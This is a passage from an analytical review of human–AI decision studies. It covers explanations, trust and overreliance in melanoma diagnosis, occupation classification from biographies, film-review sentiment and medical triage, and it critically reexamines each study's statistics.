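The clinicians chose their features before seeing any of the system's output, so it could not have influenced their choices. The average overlap between a clinician's features and the system's was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment, because two clinicians looking at the same lesion overlapped by only 0.28 on average. But the median was close to zero in both comparisons, so in a typical case the two lists of features had almost nothing in common.

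### More trust and little more accuracy

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised trust by 17.5 percent. The average ratings given in the 2023 version rose much less, from 6.72 to 6.96, or about 3.6 percent. The larger figure is apparently an average of the percentage changes for individual photographs, which exaggerates increases. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes of +100 and −50 percent average +25 percent, although average trust is unchanged. The increase of 0.24 points was statistically significant but small on a ten-point scale.

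The table shows the main results by round. The figures for trust and for removing lesions come from the 2023 version.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system's decisions (1 to 10) | – | 6.72 | 6.96 |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
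| Melanomas the clinicians would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Moles the clinicians would leave in place | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |

Seeing the system's diagnosis raised clinicians' accuracy by about six points. The explanations added another 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. With them, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. A post about the study on Springer Nature's community site says that this surprised the researchers. They found some evidence that clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin, gained more from the explanations, but too few of the most experienced clinicians took part to confirm this.

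The clinicians also agreed with the system slightly more often after seeing its reasons, by 2.4 points overall and 4.8 points when its diagnosis was wrong. Only the overall increase was significant, and the confidence interval for wrong diagnoses runs from −1.2 to +10.9. The explanations may therefore have increased overreliance or left it unchanged, but there is no sign that they helped clinicians catch the system's mistakes. Not all of the 63 percent is overreliance, since a lesion that misleads the system may also mislead a dermatologist working alone.

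The last two rows matter most to a patient. Clinicians could label a lesion a mole and still recommend removing it. Removing a harmless mole is usually a minor inconvenience, but a missed melanoma can be fatal. With the system's diagnosis alone, the clinicians would have removed 90 percent of the melanomas. Adding explanations barely changed that figure, but the share of harmless moles they would have left in place fell by nearly three percentage points.

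The clinicians' average trust also barely changed with the strength of the system's evidence, which should have been a useful cue. It was 6.95 when the system found strong evidence of at least one feature and 6.96 when it found only weaker evidence. The researchers had adjusted the system's scores to reflect its real uncertainty, and showed that uncertainty so that doctors would know when to be more careful.

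The system alone was right on 81 percent of the photographs from which the clinicians' cases were drawn, while clinicians who had its help were right 73 percent of the time. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed the study's data along with nine other datasets and tested a different way of combining human and AI judgments. A person and an AI each judge a case independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. For the dermatologists, this was three percentage points more accurate than showing them the system's advice, whereas explaining the advice did not improve accuracy. Across all ten datasets, people who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time, while independent tie-breakers sided with it 71 percent of the time. The tie-breakers were worse at rejecting the AI's wrong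 answers, but these were less common than its correct ones. The procedure also needs a second clinician whenever the first disagrees with the AI.

### Trust when the features matched

A clinician who disagrees with a diagnosis has reason not to trust it, whatever features the system used. To isolate the effect of the features, Chanda and colleagues calculated the correlation between trust and overlap using only cases in which the clinician and the system had reached the same diagnosis. A correlation of 0 means that trust did not tend to rise or fall with overlap, and 1 means that the two always rose together.

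| Cases in which clinician and system agreed | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.087 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 871 |
| Both said melanoma | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 567 |
| Both said mole | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.02 | 505 |
| All, using trust ratings from before the explanations | −0.05 | −0.10 to 0.01 | 866 |

The overall correlation between overlap and trust is statistically significant but tiny. It corresponds to less than 1 percent of the variation in trust, compared with about 5 percent for melanoma. The spread of the ratings implies that trust was about 0.16 points higher when overlap was one standard deviation above average, or roughly 0.4 points higher for melanoma.

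These clinicians' trust was much more strongly related to whether the system agreed with their diagnosis than to whether it gave the same reasons. Trust averaged 7.55 when the diagnoses matched and 4.8 when they did not. That gap is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5, or a quarter of the variation in trust.

Part of the gap may be circular. The clinicians saw the system's diagnosis before giving their own, so those who already trusted it would have been more likely to adopt its answer. Rating trust in a single decision may also be much the same as rating how likely that decision is to be right. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 British adults rated 15 AI predictions about skin lesions on their own trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87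 and 0.93. Dermatologists may separate these ideas better than the public does, but if they don't, the 2.75-point gap mostly reflects that people who prefer one diagnosis think the other is probably wrong.

The small correlation for features is compatible with the large effect Han and colleagues found when they compared correct maps with clearly wrong ones. The melanoma system drew all its reasons from a list that dermatologists had approved, so its reasons were usually medically plausible even when they matched the clinician's poorly. Clinicians also varied a lot in the features they chose, which makes the overlap a noisy measure and probably weakens its correlation with trust.

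### Other explanations for the correlation

Everyone saw the diagnoses first without explanations and later with them. Trust may therefore have risen partly because the dermatologists got used to the system, and no comparison group saw the diagnoses without explanations both times to show how large that effect was. The fixed order is less of a problem for the correlation, which compares cases within the same round.

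Clear-cut lesions are a bigger worry because they would raise both overlap and trust even if the clinician ignored the explanation. The signs of a textbook melanoma are easy to see, so a clinician and the system will tend to pick the same ones. The clinician will also be sure of the diagnosis and comfortable trusting a system that gives it.

Chanda and colleagues also compared the same overlap scores with trust ratings from the second round, when clinicians had not yet seen any explanations. If clear-cut lesions were raising both overlap and trust, the two should have been correlated in that round too, but the correlation was −0.05 and not significant. This is good evidence that the explanations contributed to the overall correlation. However, the check combined melanomas and moles, whose correlations had opposite signs in the third round, so a positive correlation for melanomas in the second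 round could have cancelled out a negative one for moles. The researchers report no separate check for melanomas, where the correlation was strongest and clear-cut cases are easiest to imagine.

The number of melanoma cases is also inconsistent. For the average overlap, the researchers count 366 cases in which the clinician and the system both said melanoma and 505 in which both said mole, which add up to the 871 cases in the overall correlation. But they report the melanoma correlation for 567 cases, 201 too many. This may be more than a misprint, because the width of the confidence interval fits 567 cases better than 366. If the clinician and the system disagreed in the extra cases, including them would have inflated the correlation, since overlap and trust both tend to be low when the two disagree. The correlation of 0.23 is therefore less certain than its small p-value suggests. The cases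 also came from a limited group of clinicians who each rated several lesions, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ratings would.

For moles, Chanda and colleagues blame one item on their list, "melanoma simulator", a mole that looks like a melanoma. One of the annotating dermatologists had chosen it for most of the moles, so it became the network's most common reason for calling a lesion benign. Many of the clinicians did not accept that reason. The researchers suggest that the system made a mistake no human would make, and they cite research in which people responded differently to a machine's advice when its errors resembled human ones.

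This could explain why overlap was low for moles, and perhaps why it did not go with more trust, but not why the correlation was negative. If clinicians disliked seeing "melanoma simulator", they should have trusted the system less in those cases than when it gave reasons they shared, which would produce a positive correlation. Clinicians who chose "melanoma simulator" themselves may have found the mole worrying and hesitated to trust a verdict that it was harmless, even though their features matched the system's. The negative correlation is also weak enough that it may not reappear in another study.

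Even a firm correlation would not show that matching features caused the trust, because the researchers did not assign clinicians to see more or less familiar reasons for the same lesion. It also would not show that the trust was deserved. The researchers had trained the system to give dermatologists' reasons, so a match is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it would be if the system had learned those reasons on its own.

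### The eye-tracking study

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find that explanations improved accuracy. In the study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed eight melanomas and eight moles, first with an AI's diagnoses alone and then, at least two weeks later, with explanations as well. Webcams tracked the eye movements of about two-thirds of them, and the rest wore a more precise eye-tracking device.

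The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent with explanations, a significant gain. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Accuracy rose from 77.8 to 81.0 percent in the webcam group. In the group with the device, it rose from 84.0 to 86.3 percent, which was not significant with only 25 people.

The researchers offer several reasons for the difference from the 2024 result. The dermatologists only had to diagnose each lesion, without rating their trust and confidence. The classifier was more accurate, and it showed only its most confident explanation, which was more likely to be correct and quicker to read. The two results may not conflict, since a true gain of one or two points would be consistent with both.

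The dermatologists again always saw the explanations second. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues cite studies in which doctors struggled to recognise medical images they had seen before, which makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered the lesions. But they accept that the dermatologists may have been more diligent in one round than the other, and a group that saw the explanations first would have helped to rule this out.

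The 2025 classifier was also built differently. In the 2024 system, the features determined the diagnosis. The researchers wanted to train the new classifier on unannotated photographs, so they gave its network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features. These outputs share most of the network, but it can classify a lesion as melanoma without finding the features that would justify that diagnosis. The explanations may have been more useful to dermatologists, but they were less closely connected to the diagnosis.

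Learning dermatologists' features also did not clearly help the classifier with photographs from a new clinic. On images from the same sources as its training data, its balanced accuracy was 86.5 percent, compared with 83.6 percent for an ordinary network. On images from the new clinic, it scored 76.9 percent and the ordinary network scored 77.1 percent. If the ordinary network had depended more on shortcuts, it might have done noticeably worse there. The margins of error are about five points, so a moderate advantage for either network could have gone undetected.

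Agreement on the diagnosis also mattered in the eye-tracking results. Dermatologists' eyes came to rest on a point an average of 14.2 times per case when they agreed with the AI's diagnosis and 19.6 times when they disagreed. With explanations on the screen, the averages rose to 16.7 and 22.7. The dermatologists evidently looked harder when the AI contradicted them, but the recordings can't show whether they were weighing its reasons or looking for support for their own. The researchers did not ask about trust in this study, so it cannot confirm or correct the earlier correlation.

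*Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists*, a press release from the German Cancer Research Center, where the lead researchers work, quotes the senior author, Titus Brinker, as saying that explanations can help prevent fatigue. The study did not measure fatigue directly, and the dermatologists made more fixations with explanations than without them. In the combined data, they made more fixations on harder lesions only when there were no explanations, which might suggest that explanations made hard cases less tiring. But when the researchers analysed the webcam and device groups separately, both groups made slightly more fixations on harder lesions even with explanations. The centre plans further studies of workload and diagnostic quality in ordinary clinics.

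## Guessing occupations from biographies: which words the AI was seen to use

The melanoma study could only correlate trust with matching features. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) ran an experiment with text in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They kept the AI's recommendations the same, changed the words it appeared to rely on, and recorded whether people accepted or overrode each one.

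### The same answers from two vocabularies

Participants read short online biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Recruitment software must make similar guesses to show people suitable jobs. In the researchers' data, 55 percent of the professors were men and 60 percent of the teachers were women. Classifiers trained on such biographies tend to misclassify female professors as teachers and male teachers as professors.

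The researchers trained two classifiers. One could use only 543 words that are especially common in the biographies of professors or teachers, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other could use only 214 words that predict gender, including "husband", "wife" and pronouns, and less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers then chose 14 biographies for which both classifiers gave the same answer with similar confidence.

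The researchers randomly assigned 600 crowd workers to three groups. One group saw only the AI's recommendations, another also saw the task-relevant words highlighted, and the third also saw the gendered words highlighted. Everyone earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The AI was right on eight biographies and wrong on six. All six errors followed the gender stereotype, with the AI mistaking three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors.

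After the task, the people who had seen highlights rated the AI's fairness from 1 to 5. They said how far they agreed that its procedures were free of bias and met ethical standards, and that it was fair to consider the highlighted words. Ratings averaged 3.53 when the highlighted words were task-relevant and 2.54 when they were gendered. People who gave the lowest ratings had overridden 52 percent of the AI's recommendations on average, compared with 31 percent for those who gave the highest. But because the ratings came after the task, some people may have judged the AI unfair because they had rejected many of its answers.

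A University of Texas summary by Gallaga, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports that people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlighted words were gendered than when they were relevant to the task. Over 14 biographies, that is about two extra overrides for every three people.

The extra overrides did not make people more accurate. Participants were right on 59.5 percent of the biographies without highlights, 56.9 percent with task-relevant highlights and 58.0 percent with gendered ones, differences that were not significant. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1 percent. Each correct override raises that score and each mistaken one lowers it by the same amount, so roughly half of the overrides in each group must have been correct, compared with 43 percent if people had overridden at random. People therefore had some ability to spot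 the AI's errors, but neither kind of highlighting improved it.

The choice of biographies partly explains why. Twelve of the 14 recommendations followed the stereotype, and six of those were wrong. Someone who overrode all twelve would have got eight biographies right, the same as someone who overrode none. So knowing that the AI used gender couldn't help anyone decide which recommendations to reject.

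It was a better guide to the classifier's overall performance. On thousands of other biographies, the gendered classifier had an F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the task-relevant one. People therefore had some reason to think less of the gendered classifier, but doing so didn't help them with the particular biographies they were shown.

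### How relevant-looking words reinforced stereotypes

Accuracy can stay the same while the errors fall on different people. Even without highlights, participants' errors followed the stereotype:

| Error, without highlights | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a teacher a professor | 58.9% | 39.9% | 19.0 points |
| Calling a professor a teacher | 21.9% | 41.3% | 19.3 points |

Task-relevant highlights widened both gaps. People who saw them were significantly less likely to correct the AI when it mistook a male teacher for a professor. The recommendation was equally wrong in the other groups, but highlighted words such as "research" gave people no reason to suspect that gender had influenced it.

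Deference to the AI alone doesn't explain everything. People who saw task-relevant highlights also overrode more of its correct recommendations about women, and mistook more female teachers for professors. The gap widened because this increase was larger for men. Perhaps the academic words made everyone look more like a professor.

Gendered highlights had the opposite effect on the gaps. People called more women professors and somewhat more men teachers, whether or not that was correct, and the gap in the second kind of error fell to 9.7 points. Schoeffer and colleagues count this as fairer because the errors fell more equally on men and women. But they stress that people had only shifted the errors, not become better at finding them. A man whom participants wrongly called a teacher because they suspected the AI of favouring men might not think this was fair.

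### When people can see the bias and accept it

Goyal and colleagues found nearly the reverse in a loan experiment, where charts that revealed the model's use of gender led people to accept more of its biased predictions. This is possibly because the charts also showed features such as occupation and loan size, which gave people more acceptable grounds for the same prediction. In the gendered biographies, every highlighted word came from a list of words that predict gender, so people who objected to those words had no other highlighted words to justify the recommendation.

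*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which people who were less aware of gender stereotypes were more likely to trust a system with gender-biased explanations.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling people directly how fairly an AI treats different groups. Goyal and colleagues had tried this with some participants who saw no charts, and it did not significantly change their decisions. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report more success. They balanced a set of criminal records so that race and sex did not predict reoffending, then asked 48 Americans to decide whether to grant parole. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendations, and some with both recommendations and a chart that supposedly showed the AI's racial bias but was generated from random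 numbers.

Participants' accuracy differed between Black and white candidates by an average of 26.6 points when they decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts as well. These averages use the size of each participant's difference, regardless of which group they judged more accurately. Overall accuracy stayed near 60 percent.

But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and luck produces larger differences when there are fewer decisions. By my calculation, an unbiased person who was right 60 percent of the time would show an average difference of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers say a simulation before the study found that the unequal numbers had no significant effect. Chance could still account for most of the fall, so the result is weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer.

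### What people were thinking when they overrode the AI

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions, which can show why people override an AI and not just how often. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half chose which of five professions a biography described. Everyone first made 16 decisions alone, then went through the same cases with an AI that was right on ten.

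For eight cases, participants saw feature-based explanations from LIME, either a bar chart of each feature's weight or a biography with the important words highlighted. For the other eight, they saw example-based explanations, which showed the two most similar people in the training data with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

The researchers identified three kinds of intuition that led people to override the AI:

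- **Intuition about the answer.** One participant knew that truck drivers can earn good money and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- **Intuition about features.** Some participants thought age should count for more than education. Another noticed that the AI had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct".
- **Intuition about the AI's limits.** Participants discounted predictions that gave a lot of weight to gender, or that came with similar cases the AI had got wrong.

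Participants did catch some errors by disagreeing with the features. In 47 cases with feature-based explanations, both the AI and the participant's first answer were wrong. Participants reached the right answer in only three of them, each time because they disagreed with the weights.

It also caused errors. In six of the 95 cases where the AI and the participant's first answer were both right, the participant switched to a wrong answer, mainly because they disputed something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. People may know that occupation matters to income but have little idea how long its bar should be.

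Agreement with the features was only one reason for accepting a wrong prediction. In 31 cases, the participant had answered correctly on their own and the AI was wrong. Participants gave up their correct answer in 18 of these. In eight of the 18, they admitted that they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the AI. In six, they agreed with its explanation. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway.

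### Similar cases instead of highlighted words

Participants did better with examples than with features in both tasks. The AI alone was right on 62.5 percent of the cases.

| Participants' accuracy | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With feature-based explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With example-based explanations | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Feature-based explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. Example-based explanations also made people more likely to accept right predictions, but did not detectably increase their acceptance of wrong ones.

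The examples seem to have helped mostly by showing where the AI was unreliable. In 23 of the 78 cases where its prediction was wrong, it had also been wrong about both of the similar people, and participants got the right answer in 20 of those 23. The AI was never wrong about both similar people in the 130 cases where its prediction was right. Users can act on this warning without knowing which features matter, because it depends on how often the AI is right about similar cases rather than on whether it reasons as they do.

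The examples could also teach people about features. One participant recognised an organisation that appeared in both the biography and an example, learned that it had to do with teaching, and changed their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher".

Feature-based explanations did better in one situation, when the AI was right and the participant had first been wrong. People then switched to the right answer 71 percent of the time with feature-based explanations and 62 percent with example-based ones. They often accepted the prediction because they found nothing in the explanation to object to, and they accepted some wrong predictions for the same reason.

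Chen and colleagues describe their numerical results as exploratory. They had only 26 participants, most with graduate degrees and machine learning experience, and talking through each decision may have made people think harder than usual. An earlier study by Wang and Yin found no such advantage for examples, but Chen and colleagues point out that it used only examples the model had classified correctly, so its participants could not see the warning that helped theirs. The weak results for features are less surprising, since visual explanations in *Engaging with AI* (2025) also did not significantly improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Showing the AI's confidence did help people in that study rely on it more appropriately.

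Participants often preferred the kind of explanation that helped them less. Eleven preferred feature-based explanations, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred features had been more accurate with examples. One participant liked seeing whether the AI's factors were "aligned with what my thought process was".

### Showing people the words they consider relevant

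If people like explanations that match their own reasoning, designers can edit explanations to match it. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with film reviews in *Selective Explanations*. Participants judged whether each review was positive or negative with help from an AI and from LIME, which highlighted the ten words that mattered most to the AI's answer. These often included words such as "this" and "to", which don't indicate whether a reviewer liked a film.

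The researchers asked people which words were relevant in ten sample reviews. They trained a small model on the replies to predict which words people would consider relevant in other reviews, and used its predictions to turn the irrelevant highlights grey. This raised explanation alignment without changing the AI or its answers.

In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews, and the AI was right on half of them. One group saw the original highlights. The other two saw highlights filtered by their own opinions, after either listing relevant words or agreeing or disagreeing with the words the AI had used. Both groups found the AI more helpful than the first group did, felt more comfortable using it and thought they understood it better. They also found the task more mentally demanding, probably because of the extra work. But they were not significantly more accurate, and they did not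 overrely on the AI significantly less. People who had listed their own words were the least accurate, though not significantly so.

Those lists were a poor basis for a filter. People listed only about 11 different words each, mostly positive ones such as "masterpiece", while people who responded to the AI's words approved about 52. The model trained on the short lists often greyed out useful words, including "best". The test was also limited because everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and two of them accounted for a large share of the mistakes.

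The second experiment, with 161 new participants, used one filter for everyone, based on the majority opinion of the people who had responded to the AI's words. Some participants judged the same 20 reviews as before, while others judged randomly drawn reviews. The AI was again right half the time. The table shows the results for the random reviews.

| | Original highlights | Filtered highlights |
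|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Acceptance of all the AI's answers | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Acceptance of its wrong answers (overreliance) | 44.4% | 31.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The figures also imply that acceptance of the AI's right answers rose slightly, from about 94 to 95 percent. Filtering therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more sceptical. Few of the explanations in other experiments helped people do this.

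Filtering probably worked because the words that people considered irrelevant were often the ones that had misled the AI. When the AI was wrong, 35.9 percent of the original highlights pointed to the correct answer, compared with 43.5 percent after filtering. Most people know which words express an opinion about a film, so their judgments of relevance were a good guide to the correct answer. Lai and colleagues doubt that filtering would help as much if the people judging relevance knew little about the task.

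So filtering appears to have pleased people more in the first experiment but to have helped them only in the second. People in the second experiment again felt that they understood the AI better, but they did not find it significantly more useful. The researchers suggest that people in the first experiment liked having a say in what the AI showed them.

The evidence that filtering helps comes from one comparison between groups of about 40 people. On the original 20 reviews, filtering did not improve accuracy or reduce overreliance, and the trend was slightly negative. Random reviews are the better test because they don't depend on the quirks of a few texts. But neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answers without highlights, so filtering may have removed a distraction that LIME introduced, and people might have done just as well with no explanation.

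Lai and colleagues were uneasy about making explanations more human. People usually choose their reasons to suit the listener, and rarely to help the listener find flaws in the speaker's thinking. Someone deciding whether to override an AI needs that help, so the researchers see a possible tension between this need and "human-like explanations". They turned the irrelevant words grey instead of removing the highlighting entirely, so that users could still see what else had influenced the AI. If a designer hid those words, the display would match users' ideas of what matters even when the AI relied on something else, much as the misleading bail explanations did by leaving out race.

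## Medical triage and other moral decisions: preferring an AI that reasons as one does

The case for an AI that reasons like its user is strongest for decisions that can't be marked right or wrong. Researchers could mark every answer about the biographies because each person was in fact a professor or a teacher. But there is no known right answer when a medic has one unit of blood and two patients who need it. Experienced medics would disagree about whom to treat, and an AI that decided for them would have to follow somebody's priorities.

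*Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor whose hospital requires her to let an AI decide which dying patient gets a kidney. She could use an AI that decides as she would when calm and rested, or one that makes similar decisions in a way she understands but finds foreign. Keswani and colleagues argue that many people would want the AI that reasons as they do, and that some people, organisations and governments may refuse to let any other kind act for them when the stakes are high. They accept that a large difference in accuracy could settle the choice. They also want the AI to report its reasoning truthfully, which is difficult because the reasons language models write out often don't describe how they reached their answers.

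Keswani and colleagues expect people to find familiar reasoning easier to understand, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly. Understanding an AI's reasoning should also help users predict where it will fail. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues had earlier interviewed 20 people about who should receive a kidney, in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Many of them used rules with cut-offs, whereas computer models of such choices often add up points.

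The two methods can agree on most patients and still differ sharply on a few. Suppose a doctor never gives a kidney to someone who would gain less than two years of life from it, while a points system gives one point for each year gained and one for each year on the waiting list. A patient who would gain one year and has waited ten gets 11 points, and ranks above a patient who would gain five years and has waited two, who gets 7. The doctor would not have predicted this from the system's record on ordinary patients.

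The rest of the argument is moral, since someone may want a decision made for the right reasons even if another process would have produced the same one.

### A survey about three equally accurate AIs

Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States, and excluded eight who had finished unusually quickly or slowly. They described three hypothetical systems:

- A human-reasoning AI reports its reasoning accurately, and its designers meant it to mirror how "a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem".
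- A machine-reasoning AI also reports its reasoning accurately, but the reasoning is very different from the participant's own and can feel foreign.
- A process-hidden AI cannot accurately explain how it reached its output.

The researchers told participants to assume that all three were equally accurate. Of the participants, 86.6 percent said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-reasoning AI, though a single situation was enough to count. When asked about 16 specific uses, a statistically significant majority preferred the human-reasoning AI for five, including advice on moral dilemmas, the allocation of scarce medical resources, bail and military targeting. People tended to prefer the machine-reasoning AI for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging credit card fraud.

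Outside a survey, people rarely know that two systems are equally accurate, and they may judge accuracy partly by whether the reasons make sense. If participants accepted the assumption of equal accuracy, they valued human reasoning for another reason, such as being able to argue with it. If some of them doubted the assumption, they may have chosen the human-reasoning AI because they expected it to make fewer mistakes. The researchers also didn't ask how much accuracy people would give up for human reasoning, and stated preferences among imaginary systems may not predict what people would do with real ones.

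The description of the human-reasoning AI also refers to a thoughtful person rather than to the participant, so someone could prefer that AI because they think little of their own judgement. Later questions tested the researchers' claim more directly. Participants rated the qualities they would want in an AI that makes life-or-death decisions for an autonomous vehicle or allocates kidneys. More than a quarter said it was essential that the AI decide similarly to how they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter said this was very desirable.

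Participants also ranked six AIs for these two uses. The top-ranked AI reasoned as they would want to, explained itself clearly and let them modify its reasoning. The same AI without the option to modify it came second, ahead of a clear, modifiable AI whose reasoning was unlike theirs. So people would apparently give up some control for an AI that reasons as they do. But for this question the researchers defined accuracy as how often the AI's decisions matched the participant's. That makes sense for someone choosing an AI to decide in their place, but it assumes that the participant's own decision is right.

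Finally, participants thought of high-stakes and low-stakes situations and rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would increase their trust. The table shows how much higher the ratings were when the stakes were high.

| Quality of the AI | Increase when stakes are high |
|---|---|
| Explains clearly in advance how it will decide | 0.80 |
| Corrects errors the user would be prone to | 0.76 |
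| Carries out its strategy accurately and reliably | 0.65 |
| Lets the user adjust its strategy | 0.55 |
| Decides in a similar way to the user | 0.37 |

Similar reasoning mattered more when stakes were high, as Keswani and colleagues argue, but its importance increased the least of the five factors. The importance of correcting the user's errors increased about twice as much, and an AI that copies the user exactly can't correct those errors.

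### Medics and AIs with the same priorities

Keswani and colleagues also cite experiments, including the melanoma study, which found a very weak overall correlation between trust and matching features. Better evidence comes from In the Moment, a DARPA programme on battlefield triage. Turek (2024) writes in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* that the programme aims to build algorithms that share the decision-making attributes of trusted people, and to score how closely the two match as a basis for appropriate trust.

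*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) tests whether a language model can adopt an attribute, meaning a priority or tendency on which competent people differ. In its triage scenarios, each possible decision has a label such as high or low risk aversion, and the model has to pick the decision that matches the level the researchers set.

Summerville, de Visser and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to AI systems that reason as they do in *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*. According to Keswani and colleagues, both crowd workers and military triage experts were more likely to trust an AI, and to delegate to it, when they thought it made decisions the way they would. The link between perceived similarity and trust is hard to interpret, because people may also see a system they already trust as more similar to themselves.

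*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) measured similarity from participants' decisions instead. The 64 participants were military medical staff, mostly combat medics. They first made triage decisions, which the researchers used to measure four attributes: how much they favoured patients from their own unit, how much they held patients responsible for their injuries, how much they protected their own safety, and whether they would leave current patients to search for more. The researchers then showed them decisions by an AI set to priorities close to theirs, an AI set to very different priorities, and a baseline AI not adjusted to match anyone.

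Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, with a correlation of 0.22 when the AIs differed on one attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several. This closeness accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either the matched AI or the baseline one, they chose the matched AI 85 percent of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlation because a slight preference is enough to decide a forced choice. The researchers controlled which AIs each person saw, so this study gives stronger evidence than the melanoma study that the match increased trust.

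Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, found a similar effect among 263 civilians with no triage training. Participants chose between casualties in four scenarios, then saw what an AI had chosen in four very similar ones. Some could click a button for an explanation, some saw explanations automatically and some got none. In the group with the button, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI had made the same choice as the participant.

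Smith and colleagues' estimates don't support their conclusion that explanations help most when the AI already agrees with the user. Compared with the button, having no explanation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 0.64 when the AI chose differently from the user and by about 0.90 when it chose the same. If anything, explanations mattered more after a disagreement, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

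### Matching values without matching decisions

Participants in these triage studies may have trusted an AI because it shared their priorities or simply because it gave their answer. Park and colleagues tried to separate the two. Their 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a presentation. Three chatbots gave advice on each. Someone who valued caring for others above achievement would have read roughly this:

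- Go, because being there shows that you care. (This advice matches both the decision and the reasons that the person's values favour.)
- Go, because it will strengthen your reputation. (Only the decision matches.)
- Stay home, because you can't sustain a friendship if you overextend yourself. (Only the reasons match.)

When participants picked the adviser they would want to ask, they chose the one that matched only their reasons 40 percent of the time, the one that matched only their decision 29 percent, and the one that matched both 31 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative, provided it appeals to values they hold.

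People who ignored the reasons could have produced the same figures. Only one adviser recommended the option that went against the participant's questionnaire scores. General values don't fully predict what someone would do about a particular party, so participants may have preferred that option 40 percent of the time. If they split evenly between the other two advisers the rest of the time, the result would be 40, 30 and 30. A fairer test of reasons compares the two advisers that recommended the same decision, and they differed by 1.9 points, which was not significant.

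The results on delegation are clearer. Participants considered six new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job applicants, and could refuse all three advisers. They did so 12 percent of the time when an adviser would only give advice and 38 percent when it would act for them, even though one of the three had consistently shared their values and the decisions those values favoured. People with stronger values refused more often. The third with the strongest values refused to consult any adviser 17 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the third with the weakest. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that the people who care most about an AI's values may not want it involved at all.

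### Questions of value and questions of fact

People in Keswani and colleagues' survey wanted human reasoning mostly for uses that involve deciding what matters, and preferred machine reasoning mostly for uses that involve finding out what is true. A match between the AI's reasons and a person's own means something different in these two kinds of use.

Most hard decisions involve questions of both fact and value. Suppose the medic with one unit of blood can give it to a soldier from her own unit, whose chance of survival it would raise by 40 percentage points, or to a stranger, whose chance it would raise by 50. The size of each gain is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows it exactly, but whether loyalty should outweigh the ten-point difference is a question of value. If the medic thinks loyalty should count for nothing, an AI that picks her comrade out of loyalty has decided wrongly by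 her standards, however good its medical predictions are. Her values partly define the right answer, so whether the AI decides correctly depends partly on whether it shares them.

Now suppose the AI estimates the gains using a pattern in the patients' pulses that she has never heard of. Her opinion of the pattern doesn't affect whether the estimates are accurate, and her surprise is only a clue that something may be wrong.

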